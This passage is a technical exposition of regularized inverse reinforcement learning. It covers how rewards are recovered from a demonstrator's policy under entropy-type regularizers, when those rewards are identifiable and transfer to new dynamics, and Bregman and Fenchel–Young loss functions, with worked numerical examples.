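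Time inconsistency violates the recursion itself. Suppose someone gives full weight to rewards today but half weight to all later ones. Offered a reward of 1 tomorrow or 1.5 the day after, this person plans to wait, but tomorrow will prefer the immediate 1, because the later 1.5 will then be worth only 0.75. The person might pay today to remove the early option. An agent regularized by Shannon or Tsallis entropy never gains from losing an option, so the analyst would have to assume that the person enjoys paying.

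The model also treats errors at different steps as independent given the state. But a driver who is tired or has misread the map makes several related errors in a row. The analyst can include the tiredness or the misreading in the state, but usually cannot observe either.

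## Computing a reward from a known policy

Suppose we know the demonstrator's policy πE exactly and have chosen a regularizer. By the optimality conditions, πE is optimal if the action values in each state equal the gradient ∇Ω(πE), up to a constant. These action values are not rewards, because they also include the discounted value of the next state.

### Subtracting the value of the future

Geist and colleagues proposed a direct solution. Take any function q̂(s,a) for which the policy ∇Ω*(q̂(s,·)) is πE in every state, and define the reward

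r̂(s,a) = q̂(s,a) − γ E[Ω*(q̂(s′,·))].

If the action values are q̂, the next state s′ has value Ω*(q̂(s′,·)). Adding the discounted average of this value over next states back to r̂ gives q̂. Therefore q̂ solves the regularized Bellman equation for r̂, and πE is the optimal policy.

Geist and colleagues themselves called this result "not very practical". The analyst needs the transition law for averaging over next states, a suitable q̂, and the value of Ω*, which has an explicit formula for only a few regularizers.

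### A reward that needs only the policy

Jeon and colleagues removed both requirements. Their reward (Lemma 1) is

t(s,a) = ∇Ω(πE)(a) − E_πE[∇Ω(πE)] + Ω(πE),

where every term uses the demonstrator's action probabilities in state s. The first term is the rate at which Ω rises with the probability of action a. The other two are the same for every action in the state.

To prove that πE is optimal for this reward, let an agent receive t and follow an arbitrary policy π. In each state, its expected reward minus the regularizer is

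⟨π, ∇Ω(πE)⟩ − ⟨πE, ∇Ω(πE)⟩ + Ω(πE) − Ω(π) = −D_Ω(π‖πE),

where

D_Ω(π‖πE) = Ω(π) − Ω(πE) − ⟨∇Ω(πE), π − πE⟩

is the Bregman divergence, the gap at π between Ω and its tangent at πE. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when π = πE. Over the whole future, the agent's objective is therefore

−E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ D_Ω(π(·|sₜ)‖πE(·|sₜ)) ].

The agent maximizes the negative of its discounted divergence from the demonstrator, and copying the demonstrator gives the maximum, zero. If Ω is strictly convex, departing from the demonstrator's policy in any state the agent visits lowers the total. The proof holds for any transition law because no state can contribute more than zero, whichever states the agent visits.

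The table gives the reward and the divergence for four regularizers with λ = 1 and n actions.

| Regularizer | Reward t(s,a) | Divergence D_Ω(π‖πE) |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | log πE(a) | KL(π‖πE) |
| Tsallis, q = 2, k = ½ | πE(a) − ½Σ πE² − ½ | ½Σ (π − πE)² |
| Log barrier | n − 1/πE(a) − Σ log πE | Σ (π/πE − log(π/πE) − 1) |
| KL from a reference | log(πE(a)/π_ref(a)) | KL(π‖πE) |

For Tsallis entropy, for example, Ω = ½(Σp² − 1) has gradient p, so the formula gives πE(a) − ΣπE² + ½(ΣπE² − 1), which simplifies to the entry in the table. The formula requires a finite gradient at πE, so with a steep regularizer the demonstrator must give every action positive probability.

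Jeon and colleagues also show how their reward follows from the earlier one. They set q̂ = ∇Ω(πE) and apply potential shaping with η(s) = −Ω*(q̂(s,·)). The next-state terms cancel, leaving q̂(s,a) − Ω*(q̂(s,·)), which doesn't depend on the transition law. Because πE is the best policy for q̂, Ω*(q̂) equals ⟨πE, ∇Ω(πE)⟩ − Ω(πE), which we can compute without a general formula for Ω*.

The two-state example shows the difference. We set γ = 0.9, and the demonstrator uses Tsallis entropy (q = 2, λ = 1). We again compute r̂ from q̂ = ∇Ω(πE), which equals πE for this regularizer.

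| State and action | Policy | True reward | r̂ | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.051 | 0 | −0.805 | −0.900 |
| A, move to B | 0.949 | 0 | 0.049 | −0.003 |
| B, stay | 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| B, move to A | 0 | 0 | −0.856 | −1 |

All three rewards have the same optimal policy, but we needed to know where each action leads to compute r̂.

For separable regularizers, the formula includes an average over all the actions in a state. Under Shannon entropy this average is a constant, so the reward of an action depends only on its own probability. Under other regularizers the average varies between states, and it becomes an integral if actions are continuous, like the force a robot applies at a joint. Jeon and colleagues solve the integral for Tsallis entropy when the policy is Gaussian, a common choice in robot control.

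### A reward that restates the policy

With the reward t, the best total from any starting state is zero, so V(s) = 0 everywhere. The action values then equal the rewards, so an agent that ignored the future would behave the same way.

If Q and V are the values under the true reward, then t(s,a) equals the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), for every action the demonstrator uses. For unused actions, t is only an upper bound on the advantage. In the running example, the sparsemax policy (0.75, 0.25, 0) gives t = (−0.0625, −0.5625, −0.8125). The first two numbers are the true advantages, but the third action's true advantage is −2.0625. t exceeds this by 1.25, the multiplier ν we found earlier for that action.

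The reward t is one of many that explain the policy. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem of Cao and colleagues for Shannon entropy. For any choice of state values v, exactly one reward makes πE optimal and gives the states those values:

r(s,a) = λ log πE(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

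Setting v = 0 gives the reward λ log πE. Rawat and Rust call log π a "trivial estimator" because it fits any observed behavior perfectly but generally differs from the true reward.

The difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose the road from A to B closes, so that both actions in A lead back to A. Under the true reward, the demonstrator would now be indifferent and choose each action half the time. An agent with the reward t would still choose "move" with probability 0.95, because t encodes the demonstrator's old behavior without the reasons for it.

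### One policy, three sets of values

Now take a single state in which the demonstrator's policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and apply the formula with λ = 1.

| Regularizer | Inferred rewards | Gap, action 1 to 2 | Gap, action 1 to 3 | Ratio of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | (−0.693, −1.204, −1.609) | 0.511 | 0.916 | 1.79 |
| Tsallis, q = 2 | (−0.19, −0.39, −0.49) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Log barrier | (4.507, 3.173, 1.507) | 1.333 | 3 | 2.25 |

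The log barrier gives positive rewards because its penalty for this policy is 3.51, and the average reward must offset that penalty to bring the value to zero. Only the gaps between rewards affect behavior. All three regularizers rank the actions in the same order, but the gaps differ in size from one regularizer to another. Changing λ multiplies both of a regularizer's gaps by the same factor, so it cannot make the ratio between them the same for all three.

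The choice of regularizer can change a prediction. Suppose we offer the demonstrator a new action that leads to the outcome of action 1 or action 3 with equal probability, so its value is halfway between theirs. Under Shannon entropy, the new action is 0.458 below action 1 and action 2 is 0.511 below, so the new action is better than action 2. Tsallis entropy gives the same order, with gaps of 0.15 and 0.2. Under the log barrier, the gaps are 1.5 and 1.333, so the new action is worse than action 2. An analyst who knows only the ranking of the original three actions cannot tell which prediction is right.

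### What a ranking tells us

For a separable regularizer that treats all actions alike, the derivative −λf′(p(a)) rises with p(a), so a more probable action has a higher inferred value. The same holds for regularizers that are symmetric but not separable, because an agent that gave the better of two actions less probability than the worse one could swap the two probabilities and raise its expected value without changing Ω.

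Symmetry is essential because a KL penalty with a non-uniform reference can reverse the ranking, as we saw earlier. Sparse policies also leave part of the ranking undetermined, because the formula assigns the same value to all unused actions in a state, although some may be much worse than others.

Even when the ranking is right, it ranks action values, which include future rewards, and immediate rewards may have the opposite order. In the two-state example with Tsallis entropy, suppose that moving from A to B carries a penalty of 0.5. The demonstrator still moves with probability 0.92, because the rewards in B outweigh the penalty. The action value of moving is 0.84 higher than that of staying, and t has the same gap, but the true immediate reward of moving is 0.5 lower, so an analyst who read t as a list of immediate rewards would wrongly conclude that moving has the higher one.

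### The same inversion in econometrics

Economists were recovering values from choice probabilities long before this formula. They usually assume random utility, with payoff shocks that the observer cannot see. Fitting such a model by maximum likelihood ordinarily requires solving the planning problem again for every trial reward.

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, avoid this by first estimating the choice probabilities from the data and then computing action values from them. The method depends on an inversion theorem, which Hotz, Miller and colleagues, in *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice*, describe as a one-to-one mapping between choice probabilities and action values. The mapping is one-to-one only after we fix the level of the values in each state. With extreme value shocks, the inversion is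 the softmax rule that turns ratios of probabilities into differences in value, which is the Shannon case of the formula above. Rawat and Rust explain that if the reward is a weighted sum of K features, the analyst has to solve K + 1 systems of linear equations once, instead of a planning problem for every trial set of weights. The estimate is less precise than full maximum likelihood, because errors in the estimated probabilities carry over to the reward.

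Chiong, Galichon and Shum (2016), in *Duality in dynamic discrete-choice models*, extended the inversion to general shock distributions by using convex duality. Let w be the list of action values in a state and ε the shocks, and define

G(w) = E[ maxₐ (w(a) + ε(a)) ],

the agent's expected payoff before it sees the shocks. The gradient of G is the list of choice probabilities. Going the other way, any w that could have produced the probabilities p is a subgradient of the convex conjugate G* at p. (A subgradient is the slope of a line or plane that touches a convex function from below, so at a kink there are many.) In the notation of regularized MDPs, G is Ω* and G* is Ω. The regularizer also gains an economic meaning: Ω(p) is minus the average shock on the chosen action.

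Chiong and colleagues prove that exactly one solution w⁰ satisfies G(w⁰) = 0 if every action has positive probability and the shocks can take any values relative to one another. This condition on G is the same normalization as in t, which also sets the value of every state to zero. With extreme value shocks of mean zero, w⁰ is λ log π.

For most other distributions, including the normal, G* has no explicit formula. Chiong and colleagues compute it by drawing many shock vectors and assigning each one to an action. They find the assignment with a linear program that maximizes the average shock on the assigned actions while giving every action its observed share of the draws. The program's multipliers give the action values, which, when added to the shocks, make the assigned action optimal for every draw. A finite number of draws can leave a range of possible values, but with 1,000 draws the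 values were unique for most of the probabilities they tried and otherwise varied by less than 0.01.

A second step turns these values into rewards. For any state values V, the reward

r(s,a) = t(s,a) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

explains the policy. If the analyst knows the true reward of one action in each state, there is one linear equation per state, which is enough to determine V. In the original two-state example without the toll, suppose we know that staying is worth 0 in A and 1 in B. The equation for A is −0.900 + 0.1·V(A) = 0, so V(A) = 9.003 after rounding, and the equation for B gives V(B) = 10. The formula then yields a reward of 0 for moving from A to B, which is correct. For moving from B to A, which the demonstrator never does, it gives only an upper limit of 0.90.

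The answer depends heavily on the assumed rewards. Chiong and colleagues set the reward of a benchmark action to zero in every state and acknowledge that this loses some generality. If we set the reward for staying to zero in every state, we would infer a reward of 9 for moving from A to B, and the policy would still fit perfectly.

In practice, the probabilities are also estimates. Chiong and colleagues simulated agents managing a renewable resource, with 30 states, three actions and correlated normal shocks, and fixed the reward of one action at zero. With 100 agents observed for 100 periods each, the average R² between estimated and true rewards was 0.34 for one of the remaining actions and 0.77 for the other. With 1,000 agents and 1,000 periods, the averages were 0.93 and 0.98. Chiong and colleagues left out states where any action had an estimated probability of zero, because the rewards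 there are not identified.

The effect of an error in an estimated action probability depends on the regularizer. At λ = 1, estimating a probability of 0.01 as 0.02 raises the action's inferred value by about 0.01 under Tsallis entropy with q = 2, 0.69 under Shannon entropy and 50 under the log barrier.

Models with shocks do not cover some regularizers, such as the log barrier. *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks* (2020) describes the two kinds of model as nested. *Perturbed utility Markovian traffic equilibrium* (2026), which models how travelers choose routes, therefore starts from a general function G without assuming shocks. It uses the same duality to derive the choice probabilities and includes the shock-based models as special cases.

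## Which rewards can be identified, and when they carry over to new dynamics

The reward t explains the demonstrator's policy, but so do many other rewards. The feasible reward set contains all rewards for which the observed policy is optimal under a given regularizer and dynamics. The smaller this set is, the more we can learn about the reward from the behavior.

For Shannon entropy, Cao and colleagues already showed that the rewards consistent with the expert's policy π are exactly λ log π plus potential shaping, so π determines the reward up to potential shaping. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also credits Skalse and colleagues with this result.

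### The feasible set for any convex regularizer

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the result to every convex regularizer, steep or not. Let d be the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and let F(d) = Σₛ d(s) Ω(π(·|s)) be the regularizer written as a function of d, as before. If at least one policy visits every state-action pair, then d is optimal for r exactly when

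r(s,a) = g(s,a) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)] − ν(s,a).

The first term, g, is a subgradient of F at d. Where F has a gradient, g is that gradient, and the paper gives the same formula for g as for t. The terms in η are potential shaping. The last term, ν, is zero for every state-action pair the demonstrator uses and can be any nonnegative number for the others. Lowering the reward of an unused action by any amount therefore leaves the observed policy optimal.

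The shaping terms come from the Bellman flow constraints, and ν comes from the constraints d(s,a) ≥ 0. Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. Lowering the reward of an action the demonstrator never takes leaves the demonstrator's return unchanged and cannot raise the return of any other policy, so neither change can make another policy better than the demonstrator's.

If Ω is steep, every optimal policy uses every action, so ν vanishes and the feasible set is t plus potential shaping.

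### A proof for one state

With a single state, shaping only adds the same constant c to every reward. The theorem then restates the earlier optimality conditions as a condition on the reward: p is optimal exactly when

r(a) = ∂Ω/∂p(a) + c − ν(a),

where ν(a) ≥ 0 for every action and ν(a) = 0 for actions in use.

Suppose r has this form, and let p′ be any other policy. Its objective minus the objective of p is

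−D_Ω(p′‖p) − Σₐ p′(a) ν(a),

where D_Ω is the Bregman divergence. The constant c drops out because the probabilities of both policies sum to 1. Neither of the remaining terms can be positive, so p′ is no better than p.

Conversely, if p is optimal for r, the optimality conditions imply that r(a) − ∂Ω/∂p(a) equals a constant c for every action with positive probability under p and is at most c for all other actions, which is the formula.

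The table applies the result with λ = 1. The first two rows use the paper's two-action example, in which the true rewards are (0, 2). The other rows use the running example, with true rewards (2, 1.5, 0).

| Observed policy | Regularizer | Gradient of Ω | What the analyst can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.12, 0.88) | Shannon | (−1.13, 0.87) | The second action is worth exactly 2 more |
| (0, 1) | ½Σp² | (0, 1) | The second action is worth at least 1 more |
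| (0.75, 0.25, 0) | Tsallis, q = 2 | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | The first action is worth 0.5 more than the second and at least 0.75 more than the third |
| (0.75, 0.25, 0) | Shannon | infinite for the third action | No finite reward fits |

In the third row, the true gap between the first and third actions is 2, but the demonstrator would behave the same way if it were 0.75 or 1,000.

### What unused actions hide

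The theorem in *Identifiability and Generalizability* shows that a steep regularizer identifies the reward up to potential shaping. The paper's summary ties this result to entropy regularization, but the log barrier and Tsallis entropy with q below 1 are also steep, so they identify the reward just as well. Even if the regularizer isn't steep, the reward is identified equally well when the demonstrator uses every action. For example, the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) fixed both gaps exactly under Tsallis entropy with q = 2.

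The same condition limits how far we can extend the Shannon formula. Rolland and colleagues state the formula for policies in which every action has positive probability. Replacing λ log π with t gives the corresponding formula for other regularizers, but strong convexity of Ω does not guarantee that it gives every compatible reward. Tsallis entropy with q = 2 is strongly convex, and for the policy (0.75, 0.25, 0) the formula would miss every reward with ν above zero, including the true one.

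For the same reason, Jeon and colleagues' reward t is a poor choice of ground truth for unused actions, where it is only an upper limit. Grading a learning algorithm by its distance from t would penalize it for finding other rewards that explain the behavior equally well, possibly including the true one.

The sparser the demonstrator's policy, the less precisely it identifies the reward. A state in which the demonstrator uses K actions yields K − 1 equations about the reward, plus one inequality for each unused action. A demonstrator who always takes the same action in each state yields only inequalities. Under Tsallis entropy with q = 2, these require the chosen action's value to exceed every other action's by at least λ. As λ goes to zero, this margin disappears and the feasible set becomes that of the unregularized problem, which always includes a reward of zero everywhere.

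### States the demonstrator never visits

A policy that gives every action positive probability visits every state that any policy can reach, but a sparse policy may leave some states unvisited. The behavior then puts only an upper limit on how valuable those states can be.

Suppose the agent in the two-state example starts in B and regularizes with Tsallis entropy (q = 2, λ = 1). It stays in B forever. Even if we know that staying in B earns 1 and moving away earns 0, we can infer only that moving to A is worth at least 1 less than staying. Staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 0.9·V(A), so 0.9·V(A) is at most 9 and V(A) is at most 10. The agent might earn nothing in A, or it might be able to earn 1 per step there, as in B. Under Shannon entropy the agent would leave B 16 percent of the time, and its choices in A would help us tell which is true.

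### When the strength is unknown

λ sets the scale of the inferred reward, so an analyst who does not know λ can determine reward gaps only up to a common factor. The policy (0.75, 0.25, 0) implies that the first action's reward exceeds the second's by 0.5λ and the third's by at least 0.75λ, so its lead over the third is at least 1.5 times its lead over the second. If the demonstrator always takes one action, the required margin over the others can be any positive number, so the analyst learns only which action is best.

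Observing the demonstrator in other environments does not resolve this ambiguity of scale, because it is the same under any dynamics. For the same reason, the ambiguity does not affect predictions, provided that the demonstrator's λ stays the same and the analyst predicts with the λ used for fitting.

### Safety constraints

A demonstrator may also have to respect a limit, such as a cap on how often it enters a dangerous area. *Identifiability and Generalizability* allows any number of limits on expected discounted costs. When the demonstrator is exactly at a limit, the analyst can add any positive multiple of that cost to a feasible reward and the result is still feasible. The demonstrator may like the dangerous area a great deal and not enter it more often only because of the cap.

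The paper's example again has two actions with rewards (0, 2), Shannon entropy and λ = 1, but now the demonstrator may take the second action at most 75 percent of the time. Without this cap it would do so 88 percent of the time, so the cap binds and its policy is (0.25, 0.75). An analyst who ignores the cap infers a reward gap of log 3 ≈ 1.10 instead of 2, and wrongly predicts that lifting the cap will change nothing. Knowing about the cap lets the analyst correctly infer that the gap is at least 1.10. Steepness does not prevent this loss of information, because the cap binds while both actions still have positive probability.

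*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also reports an experiment on a grid of 36 cells, where moves succeeded 90 percent of the time and two areas had limits on visits. The demonstrator used Shannon entropy as its regularizer and received a reward of 0.5 in each of two cells. The learner was given the demonstrator's exact occupancy measure, and its reward could depend on either the 20 boundary cells or all 36.

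Learners that did not account for the limits could only explain the demonstrator's caution by giving the restricted areas low reward. With a 36-cell reward, such a learner fitted the behavior well, losing 0.010 in regularized return, but its policy lost 0.59 once the limits were removed. With 20 cells, the initial loss was larger, at 0.10, but the loss after removal was only 0.29. The more flexible reward absorbed more of the limits' effect and so carried more of it into the new setting. Learners that accounted for the limits lost 0.0017 with 36 cells and practically nothing with 20.

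The last result illustrates that restricting the rewards under consideration can also identify a reward. With a steep regularizer, the learner recovers the true reward exactly if no nonzero combination of its features equals a combination of potential shaping and constraint costs. The 20 boundary features satisfy this condition, but the 36 do not because they can represent a constant reward, which is a case of potential shaping.

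### Why new dynamics require more

Potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged only under the dynamics used to compute it. The shaping term γ E[η(s′)] depends on where each action leads, so two rewards that differ by shaping under one transition law generally have different optimal policies under another. In the earlier example, the true reward and t had the same optimal policy until the road from A to B closed.

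Theorem 4.12 of *Identifiability and Generalizability* gives a necessary and sufficient condition for rewards to carry over to new dynamics when the regularizer is steep and strictly convex. It covers all transition laws within some distance of the original one, however small, and all levels of the safety limits. The feasible rewards lead to the same behavior as the true reward in all these cases if and only if they differ from it by at most a constant. With more than one state and no restriction on the reward, a single demonstrator is therefore never enough, because the shaping term has one free number per state and a constant accounts for only one of them.

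The proof looks for two transition laws that have only constants in common as shaping terms. We can do this in the two-state example. Call the actions "left" and "right", and let rewards go with the state and the button pressed. In the first environment, left stays and right moves to the other state. In the second, the wiring is reversed. Write s⁺ for the other state, and suppose that η in the first environment produces the same change in reward as θ in the second. Then

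left: (1 − γ) η(s) = θ(s) − γ θ(s⁺),

right: η(s) − γ η(s⁺) = (1 − γ) θ(s).

Adding the equations gives η(s) − θ(s) = [γ/(2 − γ)] · [η(s⁺) − θ(s⁺)]. The difference in each state is thus a fraction of the difference in the other, so both must be zero and η = θ. Either equation then reduces to η(s) = η(s⁺), so the shaping is a constant. The paper uses a similar pair of laws for any number of states, then constructs laws close to the original one that have the same property.

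Rewards that depend on the next state, as well as the current state and action, introduce another ambiguity. Under fixed dynamics, only the average reward over next states affects behavior. If an action leads to C or D with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both cases has the same effect as 2 for C and 0 for D. If the dynamics change so that the action always leads to D, the two rewards give different predictions.

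Unused actions also limit what we can predict in new circumstances. Suppose the demonstrator in the running example, with policy (0.75, 0.25, 0) under Tsallis entropy, can no longer take the first action. Under the true rewards, it would always take the second. But the old behavior shows only that the second action is worth at least 0.25 more than the third, so we can predict only that the demonstrator will choose the second at least 62.5 percent of the time.

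### Learning from several demonstrators

If two demonstrators share a reward but act under different dynamics, the true reward must lie in both feasible sets. With Shannon entropy, Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if

rank [ E − γ₁P₁, E − γ₂P₂ ] = 2|S| − 1.

The matrix has one row for each state-action pair. In the first |S| columns, E picks out the current state and P₁ contains the probabilities of the next states, so linear combinations of these columns are the shaping terms of the first environment. The other columns do the same for the second. A rank of 2|S| − 1 means that constants are the only shaping terms the two environments share, as with the two buttons. Cao and colleagues had stated an equivalent condition in terms of value functions, but it was hard to check in practice. The same condition applies to every steep regularizer,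 because steepness makes each feasible set a fixed reward plus potential shaping.

The demonstrators can even share an environment if they differ in patience. For two discount factors and one transition law, Rolland and colleagues reduce the condition to whether the actions differ enough in where they lead, meaning that the matrix of differences between the first action's transition probabilities and those of each other action must have rank |S| − 1. The two-state example satisfies this condition, so one patient and one impatient demonstrator would be enough there. The same condition determines whether a single demonstrator is enough when the reward depends only on the state.

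Some rewards cannot be identified however many demonstrators we observe. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes regardless of what anyone does. A bonus for sunny days raises the return of every policy by the same amount, so we cannot tell from behavior whether a demonstrator enjoys the sun. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable when the state contains a variable of this kind, even if its dynamics differ between environments. Such variables, including market prices and customer demand, are common in economic models.

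Predictions can still be correct despite this failure. As long as actions still cannot affect the weather, the missing bonus does not change the predicted behavior. Behavior in a particular new environment can be predicted if every reward change that counts as shaping in all the demonstrators' environments also counts as shaping in the new one. Rolland and colleagues also analyze this weaker goal.

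### When the fit is only approximate

The rank condition assumes we know each policy exactly. With finite data, we can only find a reward for which the demonstrators are nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that such a reward can be badly wrong.

Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The regularizer is Shannon entropy, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The first demonstrator therefore chooses the two actions with equal probability, and the second does so with nearly equal probability.

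Suppose the analyst recovers the reward with its sign reversed, so that state 1 has a reward of −1. The first demonstrator is exactly optimal for this reward, and the second is suboptimal by an amount that shrinks as β decreases. The rank condition holds for every β above zero, but when β is small the error is barely detectable from the fit.

The error leads to a much lower return in a third environment, where action 0 keeps the agent in state 0 and any other action there moves it to state 1 permanently. (The paper's printed formula has the wrong state here, but its result matches this description.) An agent with the reversed reward stays in state 0 with probability 0.96 at each step. If it starts there, its true regularized return is 5.9, compared with 15.5 for the best policy. Averaged over both starting states, the loss is about 4.81.

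The rank condition either holds or fails, so it doesn't measure how much two environments differ. The shaping terms of each transition law form a subspace of the space of rewards, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between two such subspaces with principal angles, which extend the angle between two planes to higher dimensions. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The first angle is always zero because every subspace contains the constant rewards. The second is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds.

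The second angle is 84 degrees for the two environments with reversed buttons and about 0.36 degrees for the counterexample with β = 0.01.

### Guarantees for two demonstrators and for one

For two rewards, let δ be the distance between them after we remove any potential shaping from their difference. If an agent follows the policy that is optimal for one reward when the other is true, its loss in regularized return lies between (σ/2)δ² and δ²/(2κ), where κ is the minimum curvature of F and σ is a positive constant that depends on the problem. By the lower bound, a good fit implies a small reward error in each demonstrator's environment. The upper bound then limits the loss that a small reward error can cause in a new environment.

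Between these steps comes some trigonometry. Picture two lines that cross at the true reward at an angle θ. If the recovered reward is within δ of both lines, it can be at most δ/sin(θ/2) from the crossing. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that if both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal for the recovered reward, that reward's optimal policy loses at most

ε = ε̂ / ( κ σ sin²(θ₂/2) )

under any transition law, where θ₂ is the second principal angle. The factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is 2 at 90 degrees, 132 at 10 degrees and about 13,000 at 1 degree.

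With one demonstrator, they prove a local guarantee. The loss in a new environment is at most

(2/κ) · max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max) },

where D is the largest distance between two rewards under consideration and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new transition laws. This angle is small if the laws are close. The result does not contradict the earlier theorem, which ruled out exact agreement under nearby laws but not small errors. For a good transfer, the analyst wants the demonstrators' environments to differ a lot from each other or the new environment to differ little from an old one.

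The constants depend on the regularizer, and the paper computes them for Shannon entropy and for Tsallis entropy with q = ½, which is steep. With horizon H = 1/(1 − γ) and rewards at most R in absolute value, the Shannon bound contains the factor |A|^(2+H) exp(2RH/λ), which grows exponentially with H, while the Tsallis bound grows only as a power of H. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and R = λ = 1, the Shannon bound is about 350 million times as large as the Tsallis bound.

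The bounds differ because bad actions become rare much faster under Shannon entropy than under Tsallis entropy with q = ½. Once an action is very rare, a large change in its reward may hardly alter the demonstrator's behavior. Lowering λ makes bad actions rarer, which worsens both bounds. The better bound applies only if the demonstrator actually behaves as Tsallis entropy predicts, so an analyst cannot get it just by choosing that regularizer. Both bounds are for the worst case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how far they can be tightened.

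These guarantees assume that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) removes this assumption for Shannon entropy when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the task has a fixed length. It shows that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of demonstrations. The error in each direction is scaled by the curvature of the fitting loss, so directions that the behavior cannot identify do not count. The faster rate therefore applies only to the part of the reward that was already identifiable.

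The 2024 paper tests the role of the angle on a windy grid. The agent reaches the intended cell with probability 1 − β, and otherwise the wind pushes it one cell further. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind. β ranged from 0.01 to 1, and each demonstrator provided between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then used the recovered reward to train agents in a south wind and in a windless grid where the effects of the actions were exchanged. Stronger wind increased the second principal angle, brought the recovered reward closer to the true one, and reduced the loss in both new environments. The experiment supports the theory's main prediction, although stronger wind also changes features of the task other than the angle.

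### Sparse demonstrators in several environments

The guarantees for approximate fits require a steep regularizer. Without one, a weaker upper bound still holds. For any regularizer, the loss is at most twice the largest difference between the two rewards, after we choose the shaping that minimizes this difference. The lower bound fails, so a good fit no longer implies a small error in the reward. In the running example, a reward of −1,000 for the third action fits the policy (0.75, 0.25, 0) perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain without restricting the reward or adding assumptions about the feasible sets.

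When the policies are known exactly, the general theorem still gives a condition under which sparse demonstrators are enough. In each environment, two feasible rewards can differ by potential shaping plus arbitrary amounts on the actions unused there. If constants are the only differences that have this form in every environment, the demonstrators together identify the reward up to a constant.

In the two-button example, a second demonstrator can reveal a reward that the first leaves undetermined. Suppose both use Tsallis entropy with q = 2 and λ = 1, and the only nonzero reward is 1 for pressing left in B. In the first environment, pressing left in B keeps the demonstrator there, so it never presses right in B and we get only an upper limit on the reward for doing so. In the second, pressing left in B sends the demonstrator to A. This demonstrator presses left 73 percent of the time in A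 and 77 percent in B, so it uses every action. Solving the equations for both environments leaves only a constant undetermined, and the second demonstrator's behavior lets us recover the reward for pressing right in B. If neither demonstrator pressed right in B, we would have only an upper limit on that reward, and more environments would help only if a demonstrator pressed right in B in one of them.

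## Matching the loss function to the regularizer

With a finite set of demonstrations, we know only how often the demonstrator took each action, and usually no candidate reward reproduces those frequencies exactly. To choose among the candidates, we need a loss function that measures how badly each one fits. Statisticians usually use the likelihood, but it breaks down when policies are sparse. Each regularizer has a matching loss function that avoids this problem. This loss is the demonstrator's shortfall, defined as the best regularized return under a candidate reward minus the demonstrator's regularized return.

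### The shortfall as a Bregman divergence

Let d_E be the demonstrator's occupancy measure and d_r the optimal one for a candidate reward r. The shortfall is

[⟨r, d_r⟩ − F(d_r)] − [⟨r, d_E⟩ − F(d_E)],

where F is the regularizer written as a function of the occupancy measure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024, Proposition 3.4) prove that it equals the Bregman divergence D_F(d_E‖d_r). They assume that the regularizer is steep and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency.

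The proof is short. Under these assumptions, d_r is positive for every state-action pair, so r equals the gradient ∇F(d_r) plus potential shaping. Shaping does not affect the shortfall, so we can replace r with ∇F(d_r). The expression then becomes F(d_E) − F(d_r) − ⟨∇F(d_r), d_E − d_r⟩, which is the definition of the divergence.

O'Donoghue (2022), in *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value*, gives a version that compares policies state by state. If Ω is continuously differentiable and strictly convex, then

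Σₛ d_E(s) D_Ω(πE(·|s)‖π_r(·|s)) ≤ shortfall,

where π_r is the optimal policy for r. The two sides are equal if π_r gives every action positive probability. With Shannon entropy, the shortfall is therefore λ times the average KL divergence from the demonstrator's policy to the fitted one. The average uses the demonstrator's own visits, so a reward can fit well while predicting badly in states that the demonstrator rarely enters.

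When π_r is sparse, the left side can be too small by the average of Σₐ πE(a|s) ν(s,a), where ν is the multiplier from the optimality conditions. This gap is positive when the demonstrator takes actions that the fitted policy excludes.

The shortfall is also convenient to minimize because it is convex in r for any Ω, since the best return is a maximum of linear functions of r and the demonstrator's return is linear in r. If Ω is strictly convex, the shortfall's gradient is d_r − d_E, so gradient descent adjusts rewards in the same direction as feature matching.

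### Fenchel–Young losses

In a single state with action values Q and observed frequencies p, the shortfall becomes

L(Q; p) = Ω*(Q) + Ω(p) − ⟨p, Q⟩.

Blondel and colleagues call this the Fenchel–Young loss and study it as a general way to build loss functions for classifiers. The loss is never negative, and it is zero only when p is optimal for Q. *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) uses the same loss for the related problem of inferring a linear objective from choices that maximize it.

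If we observe a single action a, then p puts all its probability on a. Shannon and Tsallis entropy are both zero there, so the loss is Ω*(Q) − Q(a), the value of the state minus the value of the action taken. For Shannon entropy with λ = 1,

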